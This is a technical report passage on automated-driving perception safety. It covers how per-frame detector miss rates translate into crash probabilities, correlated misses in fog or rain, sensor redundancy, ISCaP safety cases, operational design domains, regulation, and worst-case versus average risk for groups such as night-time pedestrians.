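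Counting to 14 is cautious in one respect, because it treats any 14 misses as a crash, even if they are scattered over the approach and the tracker bridges all of them. If misses were independent at p = 0.067, the tracker would lose the car, which takes 9 misses in a row, in only about one encounter in a billion.

In other respects the count is too high. It holds only if the tracker has already found the stopped car. If the detector misses the car from the start, 12 missed frames are enough, because at a steady 40 km/h the approaching car covers the 13 metres between its comfortable and its shortest stopping distance in 1.2 seconds. The count also holds only if the detector makes no other errors about a car it finds. Oboril and colleagues group some errors in distance and speed with misses, because these errors can also make a dangerous situation look safe.

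The number 14 is specific to this tracker, frame rate and set of brakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the 9 and the 5 for a different detector, which draws two-dimensional boxes. Anyone doing this for a real car would need to derive both numbers again.

### Misses that come in runs

The formula depends most on the assumption that misses are independent. Trackers usually rely on the same assumption. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that it is unrealistic because a detector is likely to make the same mistake on nearly identical inputs. In their example from KITTI, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames in a row and then finds it again. The detector probably lost the car because it was far away and because black surfaces absorb laser light.

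Suppose a tracker gives this car a 99.9% probability of existing and assumes a 5% chance of a miss in each frame. If it treats the three misses as independent, that probability falls to 11%, because three misses in a row would be very unlikely if the car were there. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that allows for persistent misses, which lets it keep track of a car for longer but doesn't recover the missing detections. The standard tracking score improved only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one.

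A simple way to describe such runs is a chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which each frame depends on the one before. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses chains of this kind in driving simulations, with gaps in detection that last up to 10 seconds on average. Applied to the stopped car, the chain needs one number besides the miss rate p, namely the probability q that another miss follows a miss. The probability of 14 misses in a row somewhere in the 55 frames is then approximately

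p · q¹³ · (1 + 41 · (1 − q)),

because the run can start in the first frame or in any of the next 41. The miss rate per frame is 6.7% in every row of this table.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Average length of a run | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 80% | 5 frames | 3.4% |
| 100% | whole approach | 6.7% |

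The result is 15 times the bound that Salay and colleagues calculated for ordinary scenes when runs last only two frames on average, and about 3,000 times that bound when they last half a second. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect this increase.

Whether misses persist from frame to frame depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues accept that errors caused by precipitation can be treated as independent between frames, but not errors caused by the reflectance of another car's surface, because the surface is the same in every frame. They also expect a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once to keep missing it, and suggest a separate formula for such cars.

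Their reasoning about precipitation holds for drops in the air. A drop falling at 6 metres a second moves 60 centimetres between frames, so each frame has different drops in front of the pedestrian. But rain also leaves water on the windscreen, darkens the sky and soaks clothing. These effects last for the whole approach, so it is doubtful that misses in successive frames are independent, even in rain.

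The assumption fails more clearly in fog, because fog density hardly changes in five seconds. A pedestrian whose coat is about as bright as the fog is faint in every frame, although her contrast improves as the car approaches. In the earlier example of fog with an optical range of 50 metres, her contrast rises from 9% of its clear-air value at 40 metres to 30% at 20 metres. The misses therefore cluster at the start of the encounter, before the tracker has found her, when they delay braking most.

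A dirty lens can be worse than fog because a patch of mud, like the drop on the windscreen described earlier, can hide a pedestrian on a collision course until the car is too close to stop.

The formula also gives an implausible answer for faster sensors. Suppose the same detector ran at 30 frames a second, with the same miss rate per frame and the same time limits for the tracker and the brakes. A crash would then require 42 misses in 165 frames, and its probability would fall from about 10⁻⁵ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The extra frames show almost the same scene, so they can't make the car hundreds of millions of times safer.

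Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a rough way to estimate how many frames add information. They assume that frames are highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and nearly uncorrelated after 10 metres. The car in the example covers about 31 metres while stopping, so its 55 frames count as between 3 and 31 independent looks. With only three looks, the probability of missing the stopped car in all of them would be 0.067³, or 3 in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues call their distances an ad hoc assumption, and a patch of mud could easily affect frames more than 10 metres apart.

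### Road users whom the detector never finds

In the last row of the table above, the detector misses the same 6.7% of cars in every frame and never misses the others, so it would still miss those cars with more frames or a faster sensor.

Even a small group of this kind largely determines the miss rate per encounter. Suppose a detector never finds 2% of pedestrians, perhaps because of an unusual costume or posture, and misses the other 98% in 3% of frames. Its overall miss rate is 4.9% per frame. From this, the binomial formula gives a miss rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, but the true rate is at least 2%, some 60,000 times as high. Halving the miss rate for the 98% would cut the overall rate per frame by nearly a third but leave the rate per encounter almost unchanged.

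Tests on separate images cannot show how large this group is. In Taylor and colleagues' photographs of bad weather, for example, the detector missed some road users at every usable threshold. It might have found most of them, or none, in a frame taken a second later. To find out, a developer has to record the vehicle's whole approach to each road user and report how many the system missed for longer than the tracker and the brakes allow.

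### Two sensors in the same fog

Developers often add a second sensor so that one can find what the other misses. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes separate sensing channels, each able to keep the vehicle safe on its own if, for example, mud covers the front camera. If each of two channels fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p².

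Shared weather undermines this calculation. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 30% in fog, and 5% of driving takes place in fog. Each sensor's overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245.

Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.0245² = 0.0006. But the sensors are always in the same weather, so the multiplication has to happen within each condition:

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.0046.

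The rate at which both sensors miss the same pedestrian is nearly eight times the product of their overall miss rates, and 98% of these joint misses happen in fog. These figures hold if the sensors fail independently within each condition. If both also tend to miss the same people in fog, the joint rate is even higher.

Gottschalk and colleagues express such dependence as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if both sensors always miss the same people. For two sensors with the same miss rate p,

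P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

When p is small, even a slight correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. If each sensor misses one person in 10,000, two independent sensors would both miss one in 100 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, they would both miss about one in a million, so the second sensor would reduce misses by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. In the fog example, the shared weather alone produces a correlation of 0.17.

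The chance of a miss also depends on how the software combines data from several sensors, which is called fusion. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) models fusion as a majority vote that fails when more than half of the sensors are wrong. Under that rule, adding a perfect radar to the two sensors above would not prevent any of their joint misses, because the two would outvote it. Accepting a detection from any one sensor would prevent those misses, but the car would also brake for every sensor's false alarms.

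### Evidence on joint misses

The main argument for treating sensors as nearly independent is that they rely on different physics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the errors differ, because the camera would miss real objects whereas the lidar would report false ones from particles in the air.

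This is convincing for a camera paired with a radar, but much less so for a camera paired with a lidar. The fog that creates false lidar points also weakens the echo from a real pedestrian, so a lidar can make both kinds of error in the same scan.

Radar and lidar also share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the algorithms for both sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, which makes it more likely that both miss the same object, such as the stopped car in the earlier example.

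Some shared failures come from software faults rather than physics. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats sensor failures as independent, as a reasonable approximation, when, for instance, sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. That assumption fails when a software fault freezes or delays frames before fusion. It can also fail when outside conditions combine with a worn or misaligned sensor, because the resulting errors may look like ordinary variation in the scene.

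The correlation between different networks' errors is argued about much more often than it is measured. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to classify small images and compared their errors. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for photographs of animals and vehicles. Separate training data reduced these correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, while a different network design made almost no difference.

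Gottschalk and colleagues then checked whether errors were independent among images of similar difficulty, much as the fog calculation assumes they are within each condition. The errors were still correlated, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.45 even in the group where they were lowest. In another test, five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. The researchers say these results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. But the experiments do show that separately trained networks can share many of their errors, so a claim that errors are independent needs evidence.

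*YOdar* (Kowol, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest measurement on real roads. It combined a camera and a radar on 1,006 night-time frames from nuScenes. The camera network found 34% of the vehicles, the radar network 14%, and the combination 43%. If the two networks missed vehicles independently, the combination would miss 57% of them (66% × 86%), which matches the measured rate. The match is probably a coincidence, not strong evidence of independence.

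The combined system lowers the camera's confidence threshold and then uses the radar to help decide which of the camera's boxes to keep. With a lower threshold, the camera alone found 1,478 vehicles and the combination found 1,467, but adding the radar cut false alarms from 1,024 to 449. Since the system only selects among the camera's boxes, it can't find a vehicle for which the camera network returned no box, even if the radar echo is clear. Kowol and colleagues describe the correlation between the two networks as moderate but give no figure. They also report that the radar network found mainly moving vehicles.

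Published research seems to lack joint miss rates, by weather condition, for a real camera, lidar and radar observing the same pedestrians. Until developers measure them, a safety case that multiplies the miss rates of two sensors relies on the untested assumption that their misses are independent.

### From an overlooked hazard to an accident

Even a complete miss doesn't always end in a crash, because the vehicle ahead may speed up or the pedestrian may stop. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, built a model that allows for this. It has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. The rates at which the car moves between states come from data on human drivers.

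In the model, accidents can happen only in the four braking states and are classed as serious above 54 km/h and minor below. In the first set of calculations, the car always responds correctly to a hazard it detects at once. With a given probability, it overlooks the hazard at first, and detecting it late may lead to an accident. The table gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of continuous driving.

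| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |

The probability of an accident rises in proportion to the probability of overlooking a hazard. Hazards overlooked between intersections contribute more to serious accidents, while those overlooked at intersections contribute more to minor ones. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

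They call both probabilities in the table very optimistic, based on image classification benchmarks. But those benchmarks measure error rates for single images, whereas the model's input is the probability of overlooking a hazard during an entire encounter. A detector that misses a hazard in 5% of frames could overlook far fewer than one hazard in 10,000 if the misses are independent, but one in 20 if they persist from frame to frame.

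The model also assumes that the car eventually detects every hazard, after an average delay of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds depending on the state, so it leaves out road users the detector never finds. Popov and colleagues report that the length of the delay has little effect on safety compared with errors in the car's driving decisions, but in the stopped-car example, half a second of delay determines whether there is a crash.

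The accident probabilities depend heavily on how often a late detection leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues could not measure this, so they assumed a range of values. If the car had to brake for only ten hazards an hour, far fewer than the traffic data suggest, and overlooked 1 in 1,000, it would overlook about 90 in 9,100 hours. A total accident probability of 0.0022 would then mean that roughly one overlooked hazard in 40,000 ends in an accident. Salay and colleagues assumed the opposite extreme, that every approach with 14 missed frames ends in a crash.

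## The assumptions a safety argument must state

A detector test alone cannot give the probability of a crash. Calculating that probability also requires figures for traffic, weather, braking and the tracker, each of which holds only under certain assumptions. Salay and colleagues found that published safety cases tended to skip this calculation. They cite templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) of Adelard, a British safety consultancy. One sample claim is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that a detector identifies traffic lights correctly in 87% of images, but the templates don't include a step for calculating how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

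Salay and colleagues designed their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), to supply that step. It is a chain of claims, each putting an upper limit on a probability. Arithmetic connects the limits, so a reader can trace the final figure back to the numbers and assumptions behind it.

### From crash probability to miss rate

The top claim limits the probability that perception errors cause a crash. The developer divides this limit among dangerous scenarios, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left across oncoming traffic, much as one divides a budget. For each scenario,

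P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misses | scenario) × P(crash | scenario, misses),

where "misses" means enough missed frames to make the vehicle behave dangerously. The first factor is the exposure to the scenario.

The middle factor depends on weather, light and other conditions, so the template splits it:

P(misses | scenario) = Σ P(misses | condition, scenario) × P(condition | scenario).

This sum is correct only if the conditions don't overlap and together include every case. The template therefore adds a "nominal" condition for everything the developer has not listed.

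The table shows the figures for the stopped-car example from the previous section, whose two conditions are ordinary and crowded scenes.

| Quantity | Figure in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the scenario | 0.0022 per frame | Traffic and road layout (here, an assumed stopped car every 500 metres) |
| Share of each condition | At most 97.3% ordinary, 4.3% crowded | Share of test frames (for rain or fog, weather records) |
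| Miss rate per frame | At most 6.7% ordinary, 11.0% crowded | Detector tests |
| Misses needed for a crash | 14 of 55 frames | Speed, braking and tracker settings |
| Chance that these misses end in a crash | 1 | Cautious assumption (simulation could give a lower figure) |

The two shares add up to more than 100% because each is an upper limit. With the limits per encounter calculated earlier, the sum over conditions is

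0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴,

or one dangerous series of misses in 10,000 encounters. Multiplying by the exposure gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which at 10 frames a second is one crash in about 125 hours. No one would put such a car on the road, but the example does show where the risk comes from. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, largely because so few of the test frames were crowded.

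### How the assumptions can fail

The example's operational design domain (ODD) is clear summer daytime driving in a small city, because the KITTI recordings contain nothing else. If a shower starts during a drive, the limit no longer applies, because the sum has no term for rain. The argument also needs evidence that the car will recognise the rain and respond safely.

A safety argument must state how often it assumes each condition occurs. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of rain and poor visibility from weather bureaus, and warn that it varies from place to place. But weather stations record the share of hours with rain, and the sum requires the share of encounters that happen in rain. The two can differ because people drive more at some hours than others. In November, for example, many drive home in the dark. An error in these shares directly affects the result. If 20%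 of encounters took place in crowded scenes instead of 4.3%, the example's limit would be about four times as high.

Conditions can also be correlated. Suppose 10% of driving takes place in rain and 25% in darkness. If the two were independent, 2.5% of driving would be in rain at night. But if it rains during a fifth of night driving, the share is 5%.

**Independence of weather and scenario.** A developer can use the same weather frequencies for every scenario if the weather does not affect how often the scenario occurs. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for light and left turns, but not for rain and slippery roads. The assumption may also fail for stopped cars, since rain causes traffic jams. If it rains during 10% of driving and stopped cars are twice as common in rain, about 18% of encounters with them happen in rain. Using 10% would understate rain's share of these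 encounters by almost half.

The vehicle's own behaviour can also change its exposure, which is how often it meets each scenario. If engineers program a car to avoid busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, they have to recalculate that exposure.

**Representative test data.** Measuring a separate miss rate for each condition stops the mix of, say, day and night images from distorting the result. But the mix within a condition can still distort its miss rate, for example if a "rain at night" test set contains mostly drizzle.

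In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes dividing the conditions further until the system is about equally likely to fail throughout each subset. Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. In the stopped-car example, the team used all frames with a car ahead, arguing that whether the car has stopped does not affect detection in a single frame. But distance does affect detection, so if the test frames show cars at close range more often than a real approach would, the measured miss rate is too low. The confidence interval does not correct for this, because it accounts only for the limited number of frames.

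The figure of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes depends on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. This assumption fails when fog, dirt or an unusual-looking car causes misses throughout an approach.

The template assumes that everything except the detector works as designed. Salay and colleagues note that a developer could instead assume a failure rate for the camera and include it in the sum. Including a failure rate is more realistic in bad weather, which can affect several components at once. For example, the same snowfall can leave slush on a lidar and under the tyres.

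**Speed and braking.** The car in the example travels at no more than 40 km/h and starts braking about 35 metres from the stopped car. At 60 km/h, the same gentle braking would have to start 73 metres away, where the detector probably misses more cars. The 14-frame limit also assumes that the car can brake at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. This is modest on a dry road, but slightly more than a tyre can deliver with the friction Guo assumed for snow. On ice, with Guo's friction value of 0.18, the car would need 34.9 metres to stop but would start braking 34.7 metres away, so it would hit the stopped car at walking pace even if its detector never missed a frame.

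### Quoting the example for a wet night

Suppose a manufacturer quotes the limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters for a wet night. The sum used to calculate that limit has no term for wet nights, because the team neither tested the detector on one nor estimated how often they occur. The figure therefore can't serve as even a rough upper limit for a wet night.

The true figure may be similar, because the detector uses lidar, which does not need daylight, and moderate rain weakens the echo only slightly. But spray, reflections from the road and water on the sensor could all add misses, and small increases matter. If the upper limit on the miss rate per frame doubled from 6.7% to 13.4%, the same formula would give a limit of 1.2% per encounter, about a thousand times as high as for ordinary scenes. If 5% of encounters took place on wet nights, they would add 6 × 10⁻⁴ to the sum, which is six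 times the published limit.

That calculation still assumes the rest of the example holds. Water on the sensor makes misses in successive frames less independent. The assumed emergency braking is possible at the wet-road deceleration of 4 m/s² used earlier in this report, but not at the 2.5 m/s² that Vassilev and colleagues assumed for wet asphalt. To extend the argument to wet nights, the manufacturer would need to measure the miss rate on wet nights, estimate what share of encounters happen then, and recheck the formula and the braking figures.

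### Writing assumptions down

Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines. ISCaP uses it. Goal nodes contain claims, strategy nodes show how a claim divides into smaller ones, solution nodes contain evidence, and context nodes supply background such as definitions. According to the German research institute fortiss, which has published a machine-readable version of the notation, an assumption node is an oval marked with the letter A and contains a statement intentionally left unsupported.

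For the stopped-car example, a developer might record these nodes, among others:

- Context: the ODD is clear summer daytime driving in a small city, at up to 40 km/h.
- Context: a crowded scene has more than 10 objects within 40 metres.
- Assumption: all components other than the detector work as designed.
- Assumption: misses in successive frames are independent.

ISCaP puts the binomial formula that connects frames to encounters in a context node, where it looks like a definition. But the formula is correct only if the misses are independent, which may be false, so independence should have its own assumption node.

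Bloomfield and colleagues use a different notation, in which any claim the developer asserts without justification becomes an assumption. They also recommend writing down "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. For example, "water stays on the lidar's window for the whole approach" is an undercutting defeater, because it casts doubt on the support for the per-encounter limit in rain. The developer has to answer it, perhaps by recording complete approaches in rain and measuring how long the misses last.

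Writing an assumption down lets a reviewer who knows about wet roads or dirty sensors find and challenge it, but it doesn't make the assumption any more likely to be true.

### Standards and regulation

The main standards require developers to state and justify their conditions, but let them choose the miss rates. ISO 21448 requires a developer to identify triggering conditions, evaluate the resulting risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable for both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes one way to produce test scenarios for this purpose, by combining the parameters of an operational design domain with a list of 21 driving behaviours.

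Under ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers should define the range of inputs the system will face, set requirements for the training and test data, and argue that the data meet them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case with a defined operational design domain (ODD), and measurements taken in service that can show when a claim no longer holds. Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600 as part of a trend towards standards that set objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them.

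Regulators are following the same approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The US regulator NHTSA had asked for public comments on the Global Technical Regulation. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

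The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules' safety-case paragraph deals with dependencies between parts of the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed wording to make clear that dependencies also exist between particular values. For example, heavy rain may be much more common at some hours than at others, even if light rain is not. WMG also pointed out that an ODD does not define how traffic behaves. A manufacturer would therefore have to state separately how often its cars meet a stopped vehicle.

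The first versions of the rules leave out a standard vocabulary for describing an ODD, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists among topics for future work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses part of an existing vocabulary, ISO 34503, which arranges conditions in a tree from general to specific. Until regulators agree on a vocabulary, two manufacturers can both claim to handle "rain" but mean very different rainfall rates.

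### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development, before anyone knows exactly which combinations of conditions the vehicle will meet. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from recordings instead. Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed, visibility or rainfall. The method surrounds each point i with a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new situation x then receives a score of

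α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A situation counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if its score reaches a threshold, which the developer sets using held-back recordings. If the developer also has examples known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bell curves until those examples score below a fixed limit.

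The team tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true operational design domains (ODDs) were known. With thresholds meant to exclude 10% of situations like those recorded, over 99% of the test points it accepted were inside the ODD. However, it recognised only 59% of the points inside one ODD and 46% of those inside the other, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of either. For a safety argument, wrongly excluding a point is better than wrongly accepting one, because it restricts the vehicle instead of letting it operate where nobody has data.

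Christensen and colleagues state that the result shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If a fleet has often driven in dense fog, the derived ODD will include dense fog even if the system missed pedestrians there. They have not tested the effect of conditions changing between development and use, or of wrongly labelled recordings. The method also depends on the choice of dimensions. If nobody recorded whether the lidar window was dirty, the derived ODD cannot exclude dirty windows.

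The method is also designed to draw the boundary without regard to how often each situation occurred, so it does not supply the frequencies that ISCaP requires. Wiesbrock's approach supplies them by attaching a probability to each class of situation in an ODD. Because listing a probability for every combination of conditions would be impractical, the developer specifies how often each condition occurs on its own and describes how some depend on others, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic trains, not cars.

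He argues that, statistically, any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. That is reasonable for choosing test cases, but risky for setting a safety limit. A developer who confidently underestimated how often wet nights occur could make an unsafe vehicle look acceptable, whereas one who admitted not knowing would have to use a cautious upper limit.

### Conditions that nobody listed

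A serious objection to all of these methods is that no list of conditions can be complete. Wiesbrock himself accepts that nobody can list every driving situation. Before the IIHS tests, few engineers would have listed reflective strips on clothing as a reason a car might fail to brake.

ISCaP's nominal condition includes everything not listed, so the sum is complete by definition, but the nominal miss rate must then account for every condition the list omits. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the other car has some unlisted feature that makes the detector miss it in every frame. That alone would add 10⁻⁴ to the limit per encounter, doubling it. Yet a random sample of 1,479 frames, the number of ordinary scenes in the example, would have an 86% chance of containing no such car.

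Engineers can also search for conditions more systematically. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, which involves modelling each step of computer vision and using a set of guide words to ask how something could disturb it. This should find more conditions than unaided brainstorming, though it can't show that none remain.

The template also reserves part of the risk budget for dangerous scenarios that the hazard analysis missed. Salay and colleagues mention that the size of this part could be based on the US road-safety regulator's list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% would then represent the unlisted scenarios. They acknowledge that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers. I find that assumption hard to accept for perception errors. Human drivers rarely fail to recognise a person because of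 reflective strips, or mistake a reflection in a wet road for a car. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, not a probability per hour or per frame, so a developer would still have to convert it.

Regulators do not ask for a complete list of conditions. A regulation on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex describes automated driving systems as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within their operational design domain (ODD). Monitoring in service is supposed to reveal the other situations. At the example's rate of 80 encounters an hour, 100 cars driving 10 hours a day would meet a one-in-10,000 condition about eight times a day, so a fleet could encounter within hours a condition that a test set would probably lack.

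A vehicle that misses someone usually has no record that anyone was there. Unless another sensor, a person in the car or a crash reveals the miss, the fleet can encounter a condition that causes misses every day without the manufacturer learning of it. In the meantime, other road users also bear the risk. Monitoring should improve the list of conditions over time, but it doesn't justify leaving out a condition that engineers already know about, such as rain at night.

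## Worst-case figures against averages

A developer who has measured the miss rate in every condition can summarise the rates as an average or a worst case. The average weights each rate by how much driving happens in that condition. The worst case is the highest rate among the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. A developer who sets a limit on misses in a safety argument has to state which figure the limit applies to. The worst case is usually the better choice for the limit, although only the average can be used to predict how many people a fleet will hit.

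### A limit that holds for any mix of conditions

If condition i has exposure πᵢ and miss rate mᵢ, the average figure is

average = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + … + πₙmₙ,

where the exposures add up to 1. Let M be the highest of the miss rates. Replacing every mᵢ with M can only increase the sum, and the sum then equals M. Therefore

average ≤ M,

whatever the exposures are. If a vehicle meets a limit in every condition, it also meets that limit under any mix of them.

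The table shows one car with invented miss rates, driven in two cities.

| Condition | Miss rate | Exposure, desert city in summer | Exposure, northern city in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 2% | 85% | 40% |
| Wet day | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| Dry night | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Wet night | 20% | 1% | 15% |
| Average figure | | 3.0% | 7.4% |

If the limit on the average figure were 5%, the car would pass in the desert city and fail in the northern one. Its worst-case figure is 20% in both.

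A fleet's exposures also change while it is in service. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an earlier study of an automated fleet in San Francisco in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where the usual crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove more in dense districts, and the expected crash rate for ordinary traffic on its routes rose to over 30% above the county average. A taxi service that extends its hours into the night similarly increases its exposure to darkness.

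The inequality supports a safety argument only if the data for each condition match what the vehicle meets in operation. Suppose the 20% miss rate for wet nights came from test drives that were four-fifths in drizzle, where the car missed 15% of people, and one-fifth in downpours, where it missed 40%. In a city where wet nights are split evenly between drizzle and downpours, the miss rate would be 27.5%, well above the supposed maximum.

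Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether lidar detectors stay within a limit on false detections when conditions change. The limit did not cover misses, but the statistical problem is the same. They selected rejection thresholds on data from one condition and applied them unchanged in another. Counting each frame as independent, they found that with some thresholds, false detections exceeded the limit after a move to far distances, to rain, or to a different dataset and detector. Thresholds that still met the limit rejected most of the correct detections.

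These results are tentative because frames from the same drive resemble one another. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings rather than frames, neither of their two datasets had enough recordings to decide any case. They also found that a common measure of how well a detector's scores separate right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so a developer who relied on it would have had no warning.

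### Averaging before counting frames

Using an average miss rate in a calculation can also give the wrong result. In the stopped-car example by Salay and colleagues, a crash happens only if the system misses the car in at least 14 of 55 frames. Suppose the miss rate per frame is 6.7%, their limit for ordinary scenes, in 90% of encounters, and 30% in the other 10%, where conditions are bad. The 30% is an assumption, but the camera detector that Taylor and colleagues tested missed about that share of objects at night.

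The average miss rate per frame is

0.9 × 0.067 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.0903.

Putting 0.0903 into the binomial formula gives 0.00029 per encounter, or about one in 3,400. But no encounter takes place at the average rate. Applying the formula within each condition and averaging afterwards gives

0.9 × 0.0000115 + 0.1 × 0.810 = 0.081,

or about one encounter in 12, which is 277 times as high. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of the bad condition.

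| Encounters in the bad condition | Average miss rate per frame | Per encounter, averaging first | Per encounter, averaging last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 0.000012 | 0.000012 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.000017 | 0.0081 |
| 10% | 9.0% | 0.00029 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 18.4% | 0.12 | 0.41 |

If 1% of encounters happen in the bad condition, the average miss rate per frame rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise, but the true miss rate per encounter rises about 700-fold.

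The two methods give different results because the probability of 14 misses rises more and more steeply until the miss rate per frame reaches 24%. Averaging first replaces the bad condition's miss rate with a lower one, on the nearly flat part of the curve. If all the rates are below 24%, this always gives too low a result. If any rate is above 24%, the error can go in either direction, because the curve bends the other way there.

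This mistake is easy to make because a single miss rate measured on a mixed dataset is already an average across conditions. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent within each condition. If they persist from frame to frame, even the higher figure can be wrong.

### People who walk at night

An average can hide a high risk to particular people. Suppose a system misses a pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night, and 10% of encounters happen at night. The average is about one miss in 9,200 encounters. A nurse who walks to work only at night faces about nine times that risk per encounter, while someone who walks only by day faces about an eleventh of it.

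A pedestrian's risk of being missed is an average across the conditions she walks in, weighted by how often she encounters each one. That average cannot exceed the risk in the worst condition, whether it is calculated for one person or for a fleet. If the system meets a limit of one miss in 1,000 in every condition, a nurse's risk is within that limit whatever hours she works.

The insurance institute's crash researchers, for example, found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overall but no difference on unlit roads at night. The average therefore overstates the benefit for someone walking along an unlit road at night.

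*A Data-Driven Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Safety in Interaction with Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) examined how much safer pedestrians and cyclists are when vehicles share what their sensors detect. The median risk fell significantly, but the full distribution of risks showed that this drop overstated the benefit.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, use the term risk transfer for cases in which total harm falls but an identifiable group suffers more than before. They cite a European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if the total falls. They also cite a researcher's example of automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may not accept such vehicles, even though they save 900 lives on balance.

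Their list of groups at risk includes road workers, children and people with darker skin. The tests described earlier found braking failures with reflective strips, a much higher miss rate for children, and a small gap by skin tone at night. Limits for each kind of weather and light would not protect these groups, because a system can detect most people on a dry night and still miss a worker in reflective clothing. To rule out such a transfer, a developer also needs separate miss rates for each group.

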